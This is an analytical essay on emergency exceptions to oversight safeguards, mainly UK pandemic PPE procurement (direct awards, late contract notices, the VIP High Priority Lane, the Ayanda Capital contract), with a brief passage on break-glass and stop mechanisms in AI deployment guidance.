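# Emergency Exceptions to Oversight: Lessons from Pandemic Procurement for AI Deployment

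## What emergency exceptions are and what happened in pandemic purchasing

An emergency exception is permission to skip, shorten or postpone a check because waiting for it would do too much harm. Governments write such exceptions into purchasing law, product regulation and spending rules, and companies write them into internal procedures. Both now include them in rules on when an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be used. Real emergencies are rare, so most of these exceptions have seldom been used. But during the pandemic in 2020, governments used their purchasing exceptions on a very large scale, and auditors, courts and inquiries have since examined what followed.

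In March 2020 British officials were trying to buy personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns, gloves and aprons, for health and care workers. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's account of pandemic purchasing, describes a sellers' market in which governments competed for the same stock and prices rose daily, if not hourly. According to an official analysis of 19 March, England had less than two weeks' supply of aprons and some types of mask. Andy Wood, who led one of the buying teams, recalled being told two days later to "buy as much PPE as we possibly could because people were dying". One member of the Royal College of Nursing described treating patients in a shower cap and goggles from home, while colleagues made protective clothing out of bin bags.

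Officials could risk large sums of public money by buying at once, or slow down and perhaps lose the goods to another country. In the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, Baroness Hallett called this an "unenviable choice" and judged that buying was right, because delay would have put frontline staff and the public in unacceptable danger. She added that better planning would have made the choice less stark. So a decision to skip a check can be correct even when the need to make it results from a failure to plan.

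### Safeguards, exceptions and breaking the glass

An *oversight safeguard* is a check meant to prevent or expose a bad decision, such as a competition between suppliers, a safety test, a finance official's approval or a duty to publish the contract. A *prior check* is a safeguard that applies before a decision takes effect. *Later review* is scrutiny by an auditor, a court or a public inquiry after the decision has taken effect.

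Emergency exceptions usually remove a prior check and rely on later review to find the same problems. This works poorly when the harm is irreversible. For example, a laboratory test on a batch of masks protects nurses if it happens before delivery, but a month later it mostly helps the buyer claim a refund. Later review also needs evidence, so an exception that leaves no record weakens the review meant to make up for the missing check.

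A *break-glass procedure* is an emergency exception prepared in advance. People can use it at once, but using it leaves a record and triggers a review. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to the glass around a fire alarm, which anyone can break but which stays visibly broken. Designers of hospital records borrowed the idea. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a clinician who overrides the normal access controls must give a reason, the system logs the override automatically, and someone reviews it later.

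Computer security has a similar exception for administrators' accounts. Organisations often justify keeping a few accounts with permanent, sweeping powers by saying they may need them during outages and attacks. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) treats such accounts as dangerous and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker exploited one. It proposes instead an account that has no permanent powers and can only request temporary ones. Several people must approve the request, the security team gets an alert as soon as anyone activates the account, and the system logs every action.

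In guidance on AI, the phrase "break glass" has two current meanings. Some writers use it to mean stopping a system. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, covers returning to manual work when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) fail or misbehave. It suggests an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes as one trigger. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, applies the phrase to halting a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, doesn't use the phrase and refers instead to a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "kill switch".

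Other engineers use "break glass" to mean bypassing a check. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has AI models review its programmers' code and block changes when they find serious problems. According to sysdesign-wiki, a public collection of engineering notes, programmers can force approval by commenting "break glass", whatever the models concluded. They did this on 288 changes in the first 30 days, 0.6% of the total, and the count also helped the company notice outages and hidden bugs.

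The two meanings of "break-glass", stopping a system and bypassing a check, call for different designs. Stopping a system needlessly interrupts some of the organisation's service, whereas bypassing a check needlessly may let through the harm the check was meant to catch. Standard Intelligence therefore recommends giving many people the power to stop a system and protecting those who use it in good faith but turn out to be wrong. *The Data Enclave Advantage* calls for several approvers before anyone gets emergency powers. Cloudflare's override is an almost frictionless bypass, and sysdesign-wiki advises against attaching an alert to it because an alert punishes use and spoils a useful signal. That approach may suit reviews of ordinary code changes, but it would be an odd model for testing whether an AI system is safe to release. From here on, "break-glass" refers only to bypassing a check.

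### Three ways a safeguard disappears

To say that officials "dropped" a safeguard leaves open what actually happened to it.

The law may suspend an oversight requirement in an emergency. Under procurement rules, for example, buyers must normally hold a competition, but they may make a direct award (a contract with a chosen supplier, without competition) when extreme urgency leaves no time for one. Exceptions of this kind have written conditions, and a court can review whether the buyer met them.

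An instruction may relax a rule while leaving it on the books. For example, a finance ministry may raise the sum that a department can spend without asking, or a regulator may tell inspectors to accept paperwork that they would normally send back. Such an instruction has an author and a date, but it is not always published and often has no end date.

A safeguard can also lapse while it remains fully binding, for example when the staff who should be publishing contracts are busy buying gowns. This is the hardest case to review, because nobody chose to give up the safeguard and there may be no decision to examine.

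The remedy for a missed duty depends on whether an exception waived it, an instruction relaxed it, or people neglected it. These categories overlap, since an instruction to ignore a binding duty falls between relaxation and neglect. A loose exception needs redrafting, and a lax instruction needs withdrawing. If people had no time to perform the duty, they need more staff or better software. Hallett found that officials put rapid buying ahead of openness about their decisions, which was understandable in the early stages, and that the lack of openness then continued. It is not obvious that any change to an emergency clause would have prevented that. Similar distinctions apply to a safety test that an AI developer has promised to run before release. The company's policy may waive the test, a manager may shorten it, or the launch date may arrive with the test not done.

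### The United Kingdom, January 2020 to June 2022

The most intense phase of British buying lasted about 100 days by Hallett's count, from the health department's first pandemic contract for protective equipment to the day it stopped looking for new suppliers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2020 | Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, the state-owned company that buys for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, activates its emergency supply contracts and starts to ration protective equipment |
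| February 2020 | World demand surges and the contractors cannot deliver |
| 10 March 2020 | The head of NHS England orders an investigation into late and missing deliveries to hospitals |
| 20 March 2020 | The Army joins the distribution effort in England |
| 22 March 2020 | The Department of Health and Social Care agrees its first pandemic contract for protective equipment |
| 23 April 2020 | The head of the civil service explains that the Prime Minister will do "whatever it takes" on protective equipment, including purchases at risk |
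| 28 May 2020 | The testing programme becomes a new body, NHS Test and Trace |
| 30 June 2020 | The department stops seeking new suppliers of protective equipment |
| 28 June 2022 | The period covered by the Inquiry's spending totals ends |

Between 1 January 2020 and that last date, the UK government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland spent about £42.3 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and testing. For comparison, total UK government spending in 2018/19 was about £853 billion. More than £25 billion went to testing through NHS Test and Trace, about £14.9 billion to protective equipment and about £700 million to ventilators. Hallett counts almost £10 billion of the spending on protective equipment, nearly two-thirds, as waste.

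Missing safeguards very probably caused some of the £10 billion loss, but the total alone does not show how much. Buyers also paid the high prices of a sellers' market, and they ordered without ready access to data on stocks, usage rates or deliveries. They would not have learned how many aprons the country needed by running a competition between suppliers. Hallett's remedy for waste on this scale is investment in information systems.

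### Why officials had to improvise

The underlying finding is that the UK was unprepared, which forced ministers and officials to build untested buying systems within days. Planners had designed the stockpile for a 15-week wave of influenza, for use only in hospitals and with patients who showed symptoms. It was too small even for that. In October 2019, England held 21.9% of its target for aprons and 24.4% for gloves. Of the 3.8 million masks stored in England in January 2020, officials expected only 1.3 million to be in date and usable by April.

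In June 2019 an expert committee recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board responsible discussed the recommendation in October but did not start a purchase until February 2020. The department's most senior official told the Inquiry that this pace was not unusual, given the need to consult widely. The stockpile had no gowns until February, and England, Scotland and Wales had to buy them through emergency procedures, which Hallett describes as riskier and more expensive than an ordinary purchase would have been. Slow checks before the pandemic had helped create the need for an emergency exception.

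The plan for a shortage relied on suppliers who had agreed to deliver at short notice. When those suppliers failed, there was no backup, because the department had never told Supply Chain Coordination Ltd to prepare one. Before the pandemic, the company supplied only about half of the protective equipment that English hospital trusts used. Several earlier emergency exercises had raised general worries about protective equipment, but none had exposed the weakness or properly tested how the country would buy and distribute the equipment quickly. In a 2016 exercise, the arrangements for buying critical care equipment, such as ventilators, were judged "robust".

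So the department set up its own operation in March 2020, staffed by civil servants, health service staff and soldiers. One team bought directly from China, another worked with British manufacturers, and a third sifted offers from everyone else. To handle so many offers, officials created the High Priority Lane, a faster route for offers referred by ministers, MPs and senior officials. Most of England's spending on protective equipment went through the department, which spent £8.6 billion compared with the established company's £5.2 billion.

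Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland coped better with the expansion than England. Their central purchasing bodies already dealt directly with suppliers and scaled up without their governments having to step in. This is some evidence that having such structures in place reduces the need to improvise, but the nations also differ in population. The three together have fewer than 11 million people, while England has more than 56 million, and Hallett gives population as one of the main reasons they coped better.

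The improvised system supplied protective equipment to some 58,000 health and care sites. The UK had an estimated 6,000 to 8,000 ventilators in March 2020 and more than 30,000 available by 3 August. Hallett credits the response with obtaining key equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, but holds that poor planning delayed it. Defenders of emergency exceptions can fairly argue that buyers who insisted on the normal timetable, about 12 months for a stockpile item, would have had nothing to hand out that spring. But the same record is evidence for settling the details of an exception before an emergency, because being allowed to buy quickly did not give the government trained buyers, a guide to what they should accept, or reliable information about existing stock.

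Many governments bought in the same market under the same pressure, but the UK is the main case here because of the quality of its evidence. For its work on procurement, the statutory Covid-19 Inquiry considered more than 250 witness statements, about 59,000 documents and two expert reports, and heard 48 witnesses in March 2025. It published its findings on 14 July 2026, more than six years after the first contracts. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026), it cannot publish its findings on the supplier PPE Medpro until any criminal proceedings are over, unless the chair lifts the restriction sooner.

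## How competition and publication gave way to direct contracts

Before signing a large contract, a British public body normally had to hold a competitive tender. It advertised what it needed, suppliers submitted bids, and officials compared the bids against criteria they had set in advance. The body then waited at least ten days before signing so that losing bidders could challenge the choice. In its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, treats competition as an important means of keeping purchases fair and open. Through a tender, the buyer also learns who can supply the goods and at what price, and outsiders learn that a purchase is coming.

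The UK Covid-19 Inquiry puts the minimum time for an open competition at between 40 and 65 days. According to the Cabinet Office's guidance on emergency buying, *Procurement Policy Note 01/20*, issued on 18 March 2020, buyers could cut the bidding period to 15 days in urgent cases. With the ten-day wait, that makes 25 days, not counting the time needed to read the bids.

Even an accelerated tender was too slow for buying protective equipment in the spring of 2020. The market moved so fast that officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible once it was two weeks old, so the buying team would have considered the winning bid stale by the time the tender ended. This argument for skipping competition is hard to rebut, at least for the worst weeks.

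### The legal test for extreme urgency

Under regulation 32 of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, a buyer may negotiate with suppliers without advertising first if the need is extremely urgent. The urgency must come from events that the buyer could not have foreseen, it must leave no time for a competition, and it must not be the buyer's own doing. Even then, the buyer may use the exception only "insofar as is strictly necessary". The UK took this wording from an EU directive. In guidance issued on 1 April 2020, the European Commission (2020) reminded buyers that they had to meet every condition and interpret them narrowly.

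*Extreme urgency* means reacting to an emergency that is already happening, not planning for a possible one. It does not cover a need that an accelerated tender could meet in time. A buyer also has to rule out ordering through an existing framework agreement, which is a standing arrangement with suppliers who have already competed for a place on it. The Commission added that the exception cannot be used for a contract that takes longer to award than a competition would have taken. In Britain, the health department's buying team passed each offer through eight stages in sequence, and even good offers took weeks, so some of its direct awards may not have been much faster than a 25-day tender.

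*Unforeseeable* has a strict legal meaning. The Cabinet Office told buyers that, under the case law, if they know something needs to be done, it is foreseeable.

The condition that urgency must not be of the buyer's making raises the hardest question about the UK. Officials had been slow to act on the 2019 advice to buy gowns, so on a strict reading the shortage was partly the government's own fault. The Commission was much more generous to buyers in general, writing that hospitals' specific needs "could, certainly, not be foreseen and planned in advance". That is difficult to accept for gowns, although no realistic stockpile would have met all of the demand. But if an unprepared buyer cannot use the exception, nurses and patients suffer for planning they had no part in. It seems better to let the purchase go ahead and hold the planners to account afterwards.

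The words *strictly necessary* limit how much a buyer may order and for how long. According to the Commission, emergency contracts cover the gap until the buyer can arrange something more stable, such as a framework agreement. Without reliable stock figures, British officials could not work out how large the gap was, which made this limit hard to apply.

### How long a known pandemic stays unforeseeable

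The regulation sets no date on which a pandemic stops being unforeseeable. In March 2020 the Cabinet Office told buyers to repeat the assessment before every further purchase, and warned that what was unforeseeable then might not be so later. In February 2021 its *Procurement in an Emergency* (2021) repeated the tests and the warning in almost the same words, but did not state whether purchases for Covid-19 still passed. NHS England's *Updated guidance following expiry of Cabinet Office procurement policy notes* (2021) shows that in March 2021 health bodies were still receiving advice on using the 2020 note.

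It is more useful to ask when a particular need became foreseeable. By late summer 2020, any hospital buyer could predict that staff would need gloves in the winter, but a new variant might still create a need nobody had expected.

In July 2020, NHS Test and Trace asked for approval to spend about £1.12 billion over six months on laboratory capacity. Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, asked why this required a direct award. Lord Agnew, a minister at the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, objected that "we have known for at least 3 ½ months" that testing was vital. The official who drafted the business case blamed ministers for being unable to settle on a target for the number of tests. On that account, the need was foreseeable and the government had caused the delay, both of which the exception is supposed to exclude, even though the laboratories may still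 have been urgently needed.

The 25-day tender can serve as a rough test of urgency. If a buyer could have started one when it first knew of the need, and finished in time, then the buyer caused the urgency. Under this test, the exception would expire for gloves but remain available for a new variant. Purchases that are both late and necessary would still pose a dilemma, but the test would show who caused the delay.

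### What buyers did with the exception

Across government, new pandemic contracts up to 31 July 2020 came to £17.3 billion. The National Audit Office found that buyers awarded £10.5 billion of this without competition and almost £0.2 billion, about 1% of the total, through a competitive process. The remaining £6.7 billion went directly to suppliers on framework agreements, who would have competed at an earlier stage.

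The Department of Health and Social Care signed roughly 400 contracts for protective equipment, all of them direct awards. In 2019, direct awards made up 7% of all UK public contract awards, according to an estimate given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The department was also unused to working on this scale. It had awarded 174 contracts, worth £1.1 billion, in all of 2019-20.

Without a tender, officials had to check for themselves that a supplier was real, solvent and able to deliver. They generally had 24 to 48 hours to do this and, from April 2020, only four hours if the offer looked promising. At first, they were too short of staff to complete full reports at the start of the process, so they left the risk to the team that closed the deals. Professor Albert Sanchez-Graells, the Inquiry's expert on emergency procurement, said this was dangerous because by the closing stage there may have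 been heavy pressure to sign with anyone who appeared to have the goods.

The department signed contracts worth £1.5 billion with 71 suppliers before it had standardised its financial and company checks. In 2020 it told the auditors that 62 of these contracts had been delivered and three cancelled, and that 0.5% by volume of all the equipment the buying team had received had failed. That figure proved far too low, as the department later classed 3.86 billion items as unfit for onward distribution. Faster company checks cannot explain all of these failures, because a sound company can still supply unsuitable equipment.

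Fraud is a more direct measure of poor vetting. The department estimates it lost £256 million to fraud on protective equipment, about 3% of the £8.6 billion it spent. This is a small part of the total waste, but some of it was probably avoidable. The department's anti-fraud unit had ten staff and no formal role in the purchases. An effective anti-fraud strategy was not in place until 1 June 2020, when supplies had already stabilised. The National Crime Agency began checking suppliers against its intelligence database only in May. It checked 6,269 companies and passed on information about 40 it considered higher risk. The government could have arranged access to that database before any emergency.

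Officials were supposed to keep a written justification for each direct award. The National Audit Office examined 20 contracts, chosen because they looked risky, so its results cannot show how common the problems were. In some cases it found no full record of why the buyer had used the emergency procedure or picked that supplier. Buyers signed other contracts after the work had started. In June 2020, for example, the Cabinet Office signed an £840,000 contract for communications work, including focus groups, and backdated it to early March.

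### Publication remained compulsory

The duty to publish still applied to contracts awarded without competition. Buyers had 30 days to submit a contract award notice naming the supplier and the value, a deadline the Cabinet Office repeated in its March 2020 guidance. The notice matters more after a direct award than after a tender, as the campaign group Good Law Project argued in the High Court. Without an earlier advertisement, the public cannot know that a contract exists until the notice appears.

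Buyers missed the deadline in all four nations of the UK.

| Buyer | Contracts counted | Notices published late |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care (England) | 535 | 504 (94%) |
| NHS National Services Scotland | 74 | 59 (80%) |
| NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership | 16, sampled from 35 | 9 (56%) |
| Business Services Organisation (Northern Ireland) | 48 | 7 (15%) |

The Department of Health and Social Care published some contracts months after agreeing to them. It agreed to buy £252 million of face masks from Ayanda Capital around 29 April 2020, but published the award notice on 2 July and the contract on 4 September, according to Mr Justice Chamberlain's judgment in *Good Law Project v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2021). Tussell, a consultancy commissioned by the claimants in that case, found that by early October 2020 the department had spent about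 £15 billion on protective equipment but had published contracts worth only £2.68 billion.

The counts differ between datasets. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes the 535 contracts as direct awards for protective equipment, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals of about 400 and, elsewhere, 374. The 535 figure comes from a High Court ruling that, as quoted by The London Economic, covers "supplies and services relating to Covid-19", a broader category that probably explains the gap. The National Audit Office examined a different duty, to post basic details on a government website within a recommended 90 days. Buyers met that limit for 25% of 1,664 contracts above £25,000. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament reports 912 late disclosures, or 66%, between February and November 2020. The rate depends on the contracts and deadline used, but in every count that covers the whole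 of government or the health department, most disclosures were late.

The department did not know how many notices it had published on time. In January 2021 it told the court that the figure was 303 out of 520. Chamberlain noticed that this was impossible given the department's count from a month earlier, and the department's lawyers conceded the error. The corrected figures showed that 31 notices were on time. The department also could not find the documents for ten of its protective equipment contracts.

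### Why the notices were late

Rick Webb, the department's head of procurement, told the court that information normally held in one purchasing system was scattered across shared mailboxes and at least four IT systems. Staff on loan from other departments could not easily access the health department's systems. Nobody could amend a notice after publication, so each one first went through a "mini audit", often done by people who had not worked on the purchase. In the early months it was not always clear which department was responsible for publishing. Webb argued that hiring more people would not have helped quickly, because experienced staff would have had to stop work to train them.

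Webb denied that anyone had decided to give publication a lower priority, and the judge accepted this. Webb had repeatedly reminded his teams of the 30-day rule, but did not learn until August 2020 that government policy also called for publishing the text of contracts within 20 days. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later" because saving lives came first.

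This defence is reasonable for the first weeks, when staff filling in notices might otherwise have been buying gowns, but it is weaker for the summer and autumn. The claimants objected that a notice contains only basic data, and that the explanation for skipping competition was identical in the three cases they examined. The number of contracts does not fully explain the late notices either. Scotland had 74 contracts to report and Northern Ireland 48, yet Scotland's rate of late notices was more than five times as high.

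Both sides in the case agreed that neither workload nor the public health emergency legally excused a late notice, and the court declared the department's failure unlawful. In the UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week's NAO report* (2020), ministers had answered the charge of poor transparency by describing their checks on suppliers and pointing to the March guidance, which referred to publication requirements but is poor evidence that anyone met them.

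Even if published on time, notices would have left gaps in the public record. The devolved administrations did not have to publish a notice when the supplier was in a country outside the relevant trade agreements, such as China. The notice for the largest Welsh protective equipment contract named a Welsh broker but not the Chinese company that supplied the goods. Scotland did not publish contract values until December 2024.

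### How other governments handled the same problem

The European Commission stressed speed as much as the British did. It told buyers that they could purchase within days or even hours, telephone suppliers, and send representatives to countries that held stock. But unlike the Cabinet Office's first guidance, it distinguished buying without an advertisement from buying without competition. Buyers could negotiate with several suppliers without advertising, but they could go straight to a single chosen supplier only if no other could deliver in time. For medium-term needs, the Commission recommended accelerated tenders as a more reliable way to get value for money. The Cabinet Office moved closer to this position in February 2021, when it advised buyers to consider an informal competition before a direct award.

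American rules dealt more directly with duration. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation as it stood in 2020, an agency could limit competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", where delay would seriously injure the government, but it still had to approach as many suppliers as was practicable. Officials could write the justification after the award, but the contract could not run for more than a year unless the head of the agency found exceptional circumstances. A fixed limit like this requires a named senior official to decide whether to continue, although it does not settle whether the emergency is over.

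In March 2020 Ukraine relaxed its competition rules but tightened its publication rules. It exempted buyers of Covid-19 supplies from ordinary tendering and required them to report each contract within a day on Prozorro, the country's public purchasing platform. As written, these rules were far better for the public than the British ones. The reports could still have been incomplete or late, and Scotland's experience is a reason for caution. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): procurement regulations for public bodies* (2020) also stated that buyers "must" publish their direct awards on a single national website. Although Scotland had used such a site for years, four-fifths of its notices for protective equipment were late.

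## How a priority lane changed which suppliers were considered

The Department of Health and Social Care was buying without competitions, so it needed another way to sort offers. In about 15 weeks in 2020, it received some 25,000 offers of protective equipment from 15,000 suppliers, and it had no agreed way of deciding which to read first. Offers were out of date after two weeks, so a waiting supplier could lose its chance before anyone had judged its goods.

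According to Hallett, Cabinet Office officials warned the department on 23 March not to appeal to the public for protective equipment until it had a proper system for sorting the replies. An appeal for ventilators a week earlier had brought in about 700 offers within days, of which only 40 deserved a follow-up. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, went ahead with the appeal anyway. Hancock thought any increase in offers was worth having. An online form opened on 30 March and drew about 3,000 offers in its first week, before Hancock made the public appeal on 10 April. On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers and preparing to award three contracts.

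### From referral to contract

Many would-be suppliers bypassed the form and wrote to a minister, an MP or a senior official, who passed the offer on and often pressed the buying team for updates. In late March Emily Lawson, NHS England's chief commercial officer, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a dedicated mailbox, which became the High Priority Lane. Its staff were first called the High Priority and VIP Assessment Team. Max Cairnduff, the Cabinet Office official who took over in April, dropped "VIP" because he thought it gave the wrong impression.

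A personal acquaintance could be enough to get an offer into the lane. Mrs Justice O'Farrell's 2022 High Court judgment in *Good Law Project and EveryDoctor v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reproduces the emails about PestFix, a company that mainly supplied pest controllers. On 26 March one of its owners, a friend of the father-in-law of the health department's chief commercial officer, wrote to the officer. The next day a consultant on the buying team forwarded the offer with the words "One for the VIP list please". The lead was reasonable, because PestFix already sold protective equipment and had contacts in Chinese factories, but the consultant put it on the list before anyone had checked those contacts.

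Priority lane staff aimed to contact a supplier within 24 hours. A dedicated caseworker then collected the supplier's documents and explained what was missing. Suppliers who used the form could also get a call from a caseworker, but only after an initial sift, and they were not guaranteed feedback. Official guidance set less demanding criteria for the lane at this first stage.

Specialists then carried out the technical check, comparing the supplier's certificates and test reports with the published specifications. If the offer passed, another team negotiated the price and terms, and an accounting officer, a senior official answerable for the spending, decided whether to approve the contract. The formal tests from the technical check onwards were the same for every supplier. O'Farrell records that the accounting officers did not know whether an offer had come through the lane.

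The accounting officers who gave this blind final approval could not correct an earlier preference, because they saw only the offers that had reached them. The technical check was a bottleneck, and offers from the lane generally reached it sooner. In April, Cairnduff suggested going further and giving "some weighting" to a VIP lead over an equally good non-VIP one. The technical team refused. Cairnduff later told the Inquiry that the suggestion had been a mistake, made while "buried in an ocean of cases".

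The lane also drew staff away from other offers. At its height, 38 of the buying operation's roughly 508 officials worked on it, including some of the more experienced ones. According to an internal update from April 2020, quoted by Hallett, "VIP escalation" was obstructing "more viable opportunities" from larger manufacturers.

### How much better the odds were

The department's figures, as Hallett reports them, show a large gap in success rates and a less flattering picture of the contracts that followed.

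| | High Priority Lane | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (12.6%) | 160 (1.05%) |
| Contracts awarded | 117 | 257 |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 13 (11%) | 73 (28%) |
| Contracts with a quality problem | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Dividing 12.6% by 1.05% gives a ratio of about 12. Hallett puts it at about 13 because she rounds the rates to 13% and 1% before dividing. Her footnote describes a different calculation, contracts divided by suppliers, which would give a ratio of about 16. A ratio of 12 best fits the published supplier counts. In its 2020 investigation, the National Audit Office counted 47 successful suppliers out of 493 in the lane and 104 out of 14,892 outside it, a ratio of nearly 14 between the two success rates.

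None of these ratios isolates the effect of the lane, because the average offer outside it was probably much weaker. Anyone could fill in the online form, and many who did had no stock or only small quantities. A referral also did not guarantee a contract, and 376 of the 430 suppliers in the lane won nothing. Measuring the lane's effect would require comparing offers of the same product, at a similar price and volume, made in the same week, and the published totals do not allow this.

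The testing programme also had a priority mailbox, for offers from politicians and senior officials and other promising leads. About 16% of these offers led to a contract, compared with 5.4% to 7.3% in the other mailboxes. That is a much smaller advantage, though again nobody has shown that the priority offers and the others were comparable.

### What the lane bought

In the available data, the lane's contracts did worse than the others in three respects, although each comparison has weaknesses. If the lane had simply attracted better offers, its contracts should have done at least as well.

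Buyers made a smaller share of contracts directly with manufacturers inside the priority lane than outside it. Each intermediary adds a margin, and a buyer dealing with one finds it harder to confirm that the goods exist. Information on whether the supplier was a manufacturer is missing for 9% of the lane's contracts and 23% of the others. Even if all the missing contracts in the lane had been with manufacturers, and none of those outside it, the lane's share would be about 21%, compared with 28% outside it. Jonathan Marron, a director general at the health department, defended the use of intermediaries, saying they understood the market and the logistics better than the department did.

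Average unit prices were also higher in the lane for every type of equipment. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition (2026), a group of campaigning organisations, puts the difference at 80%. The department's price data cover only 262 contracts, each for a single type of item, and are not adjusted for specification, contract date, delivery speed, freight or insurance. Hallett notes that earlier purchases would have cost more. The 80% is therefore not a measure of what favouritism cost.

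The quality problems are more worrying. After checks that lasted until June 2023, the department found problems with 18% of the lane's contracts and 7% of the others, a rate about 2.4 times as high. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition says three times, and also cites a 2022 National Audit Office finding that 53% of 51 suppliers in the lane had provided some equipment then considered unsuitable. That percentage is higher partly because it counts suppliers, who could hold several contracts, and partly because the checks were unfinished. The lane's higher rate of problems may also reflect the size of its contracts, since a larger order has more items that can be faulty. The lane accounted for 31% of contracts but 49% of the money, or about £36 million per contract against £17 million outside it.

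Timing could partly explain all three gaps. Marron told the Inquiry that the department dealt more directly with manufacturers as the months passed, and Hallett reports that the lane closed in May, while other buying continued until the end of June. Comparing contracts signed in the same weeks would be much more informative. Still, the existing data don't support the belief that a referral indicated a better supplier.

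### The officials' defence

The people who ran the lane believed its offers were better. Cairnduff and two of the buying team's managers, Andy Wood and Chris Hall, all told the Inquiry that this was their experience. Hall argued that the lane's success rate came from "the nature of the offers in the queue", which tended to be larger and more credible. At least one caseworker disagreed at the time. In an email published by the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition, an official newly promoted to the lane complained about suppliers who insisted on contacting ministers directly, and added that "only one so far has proved any use."

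Hallett accepts that the source of an offer can matter, since an established manufacturer deserves more attention than somebody offering to knit protective equipment by hand. She objects that officials assessed the referrer instead of the supplier. Nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave relevant evidence had made no checks on the companies they recommended. They may have known the owner socially or through business, but that did little to show whether a factory could deliver gowns.

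Officials also argued that the lane limited disruption. Referrers kept asking for updates, and some suppliers threatened to complain to ministers or the press. Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, thought it unrealistic to expect major companies to fill in a web form. Having one team deal with these demands protected the other teams, and officials regarded the arrangement as "the lesser of two evils".

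This is a good argument for having a separate team answer ministers' emails, but not for assessing their contacts' offers sooner. A small group could have handled the correspondence while every offer waited in the same queue, sorted by product, quantity and evidence of supply. Referrers would presumably have complained about the wait, but the team could have answered those complaints.

### Ayanda Capital and the missing question

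One of the largest contracts to come through the lane shows how a connection could help an offer without anyone examining the connection as a conflict of interest. On 9 April 2020 Andrew Mills, an adviser to Ayanda Capital, wrote to three contacts in the NHS offering 50 million FFP2 respirator masks. Officials asked him to use the online form. According to the correspondence in O'Farrell's judgment, he then wrote to a director at the Department for International Trade on 14 April that the deal needed "Ministerial attention" and that the French and American governments were interested.

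The next day the trade department asked the buying team to "treat this as a VIP case", adding, "This will be credible". Mills had been an adviser to the Board of Trade, a government advisory body overseen by the trade secretary. The offer entered the lane that day, and a caseworker sent the documents to the technical team for a "really urgent review".

The technical team rejected the masks on 17 April because their certificate covered other types of mask. Mills sent more information the day he was told, and officials gave him a letter of intent conditional on proper certification. On 20 April his caseworker learned that surgical masks were in demand and asked whether he could get those too. The surgical masks also failed the technical check at first, but by 27 April new test reports and certificates had satisfied the technical team on both products. Other suppliers could also send in missing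 evidence, but they could not count on a caseworker to tell them what the government wanted next.

Mills then named Ayanda as the seller instead of the company in the original offer. Ayanda had no experience of supplying protective equipment, and on 28 April a due diligence check rated it red, the highest of three risk levels, because no financial information was available. The department signed the £252.5 million contract two days later, three weeks after the first email. The price was reasonable for the time, and Ayanda delivered. But the department did not distribute the FFP2 masks to the NHS, because they had ear loops instead of head straps.

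Before signing, the Department of Health and Social Care had asked its new suppliers about conflicts of interest. The form covered friends, relatives and other associations at the department and its agencies. Mills's link was with the trade department, so Ayanda could truthfully declare that it had no conflict. Yet the official in charge of finding new suppliers told the Inquiry that Mills's past work with the government had given him confidence in Mills. The connection counted in the offer's favour, but nothing on the form prompted anyone to consider it as a risk. Hallett concludes that there was at least a possible or perceived conflict, which officials should have identified and managed.

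The form suited a department that bought for itself, but in 2020 the buying team included staff from several departments and took referrals from all over government. The National Audit Office found the same gap in the ministerial code and other codes of conduct, which covered how to manage interests within one department but not across several. In the cases it examined, ministers had declared their interests properly, and it found no evidence that they had taken part in the purchasing decisions. Officials did not get better guidance until the spring of 2021. An extra question about who had recommended the supplier and how they knew each other would probably have revealed the Ayanda connection.

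### Favourable treatment without proven corruption

Hallett found no evidence of cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts, though her findings on PPE Medpro remain unpublished. She did find that some suppliers received favourable treatment earlier in the process. The High Court had already ruled the lane unlawful in 2022. Halliday and Sammour (2022), barristers for the claimants, explain that the court ruled this way because a referral alone did not justify preferring one of two similar offers.

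Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had a connection with the governing Conservative Party, and none of the others represented another party. This is partly because officials at first told only ministers, their advisers and senior civil servants that the lane existed, so most referrals came from ministers' offices. Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs, trade union officials and NHS staff also used the lane, so the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition goes too far in describing it as based solely on referrals by politicians of the ruling party. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour frontbencher, put forward about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all.

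A supplier's status could affect how officials handled an offer even if nobody intervened in the award. David Meller, whose fashion company won seven contracts worth about £164 million, was a friend of the cabinet minister Michael Gove and had donated to his 2016 leadership campaign. Gove said he had no influence over the awards, and Hallett does not find otherwise. But officials described the offer in documents as a "VIP" request and noted that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear". These remarks had no bearing on the quality of the goods and could only encourage a junior caseworker to hurry.

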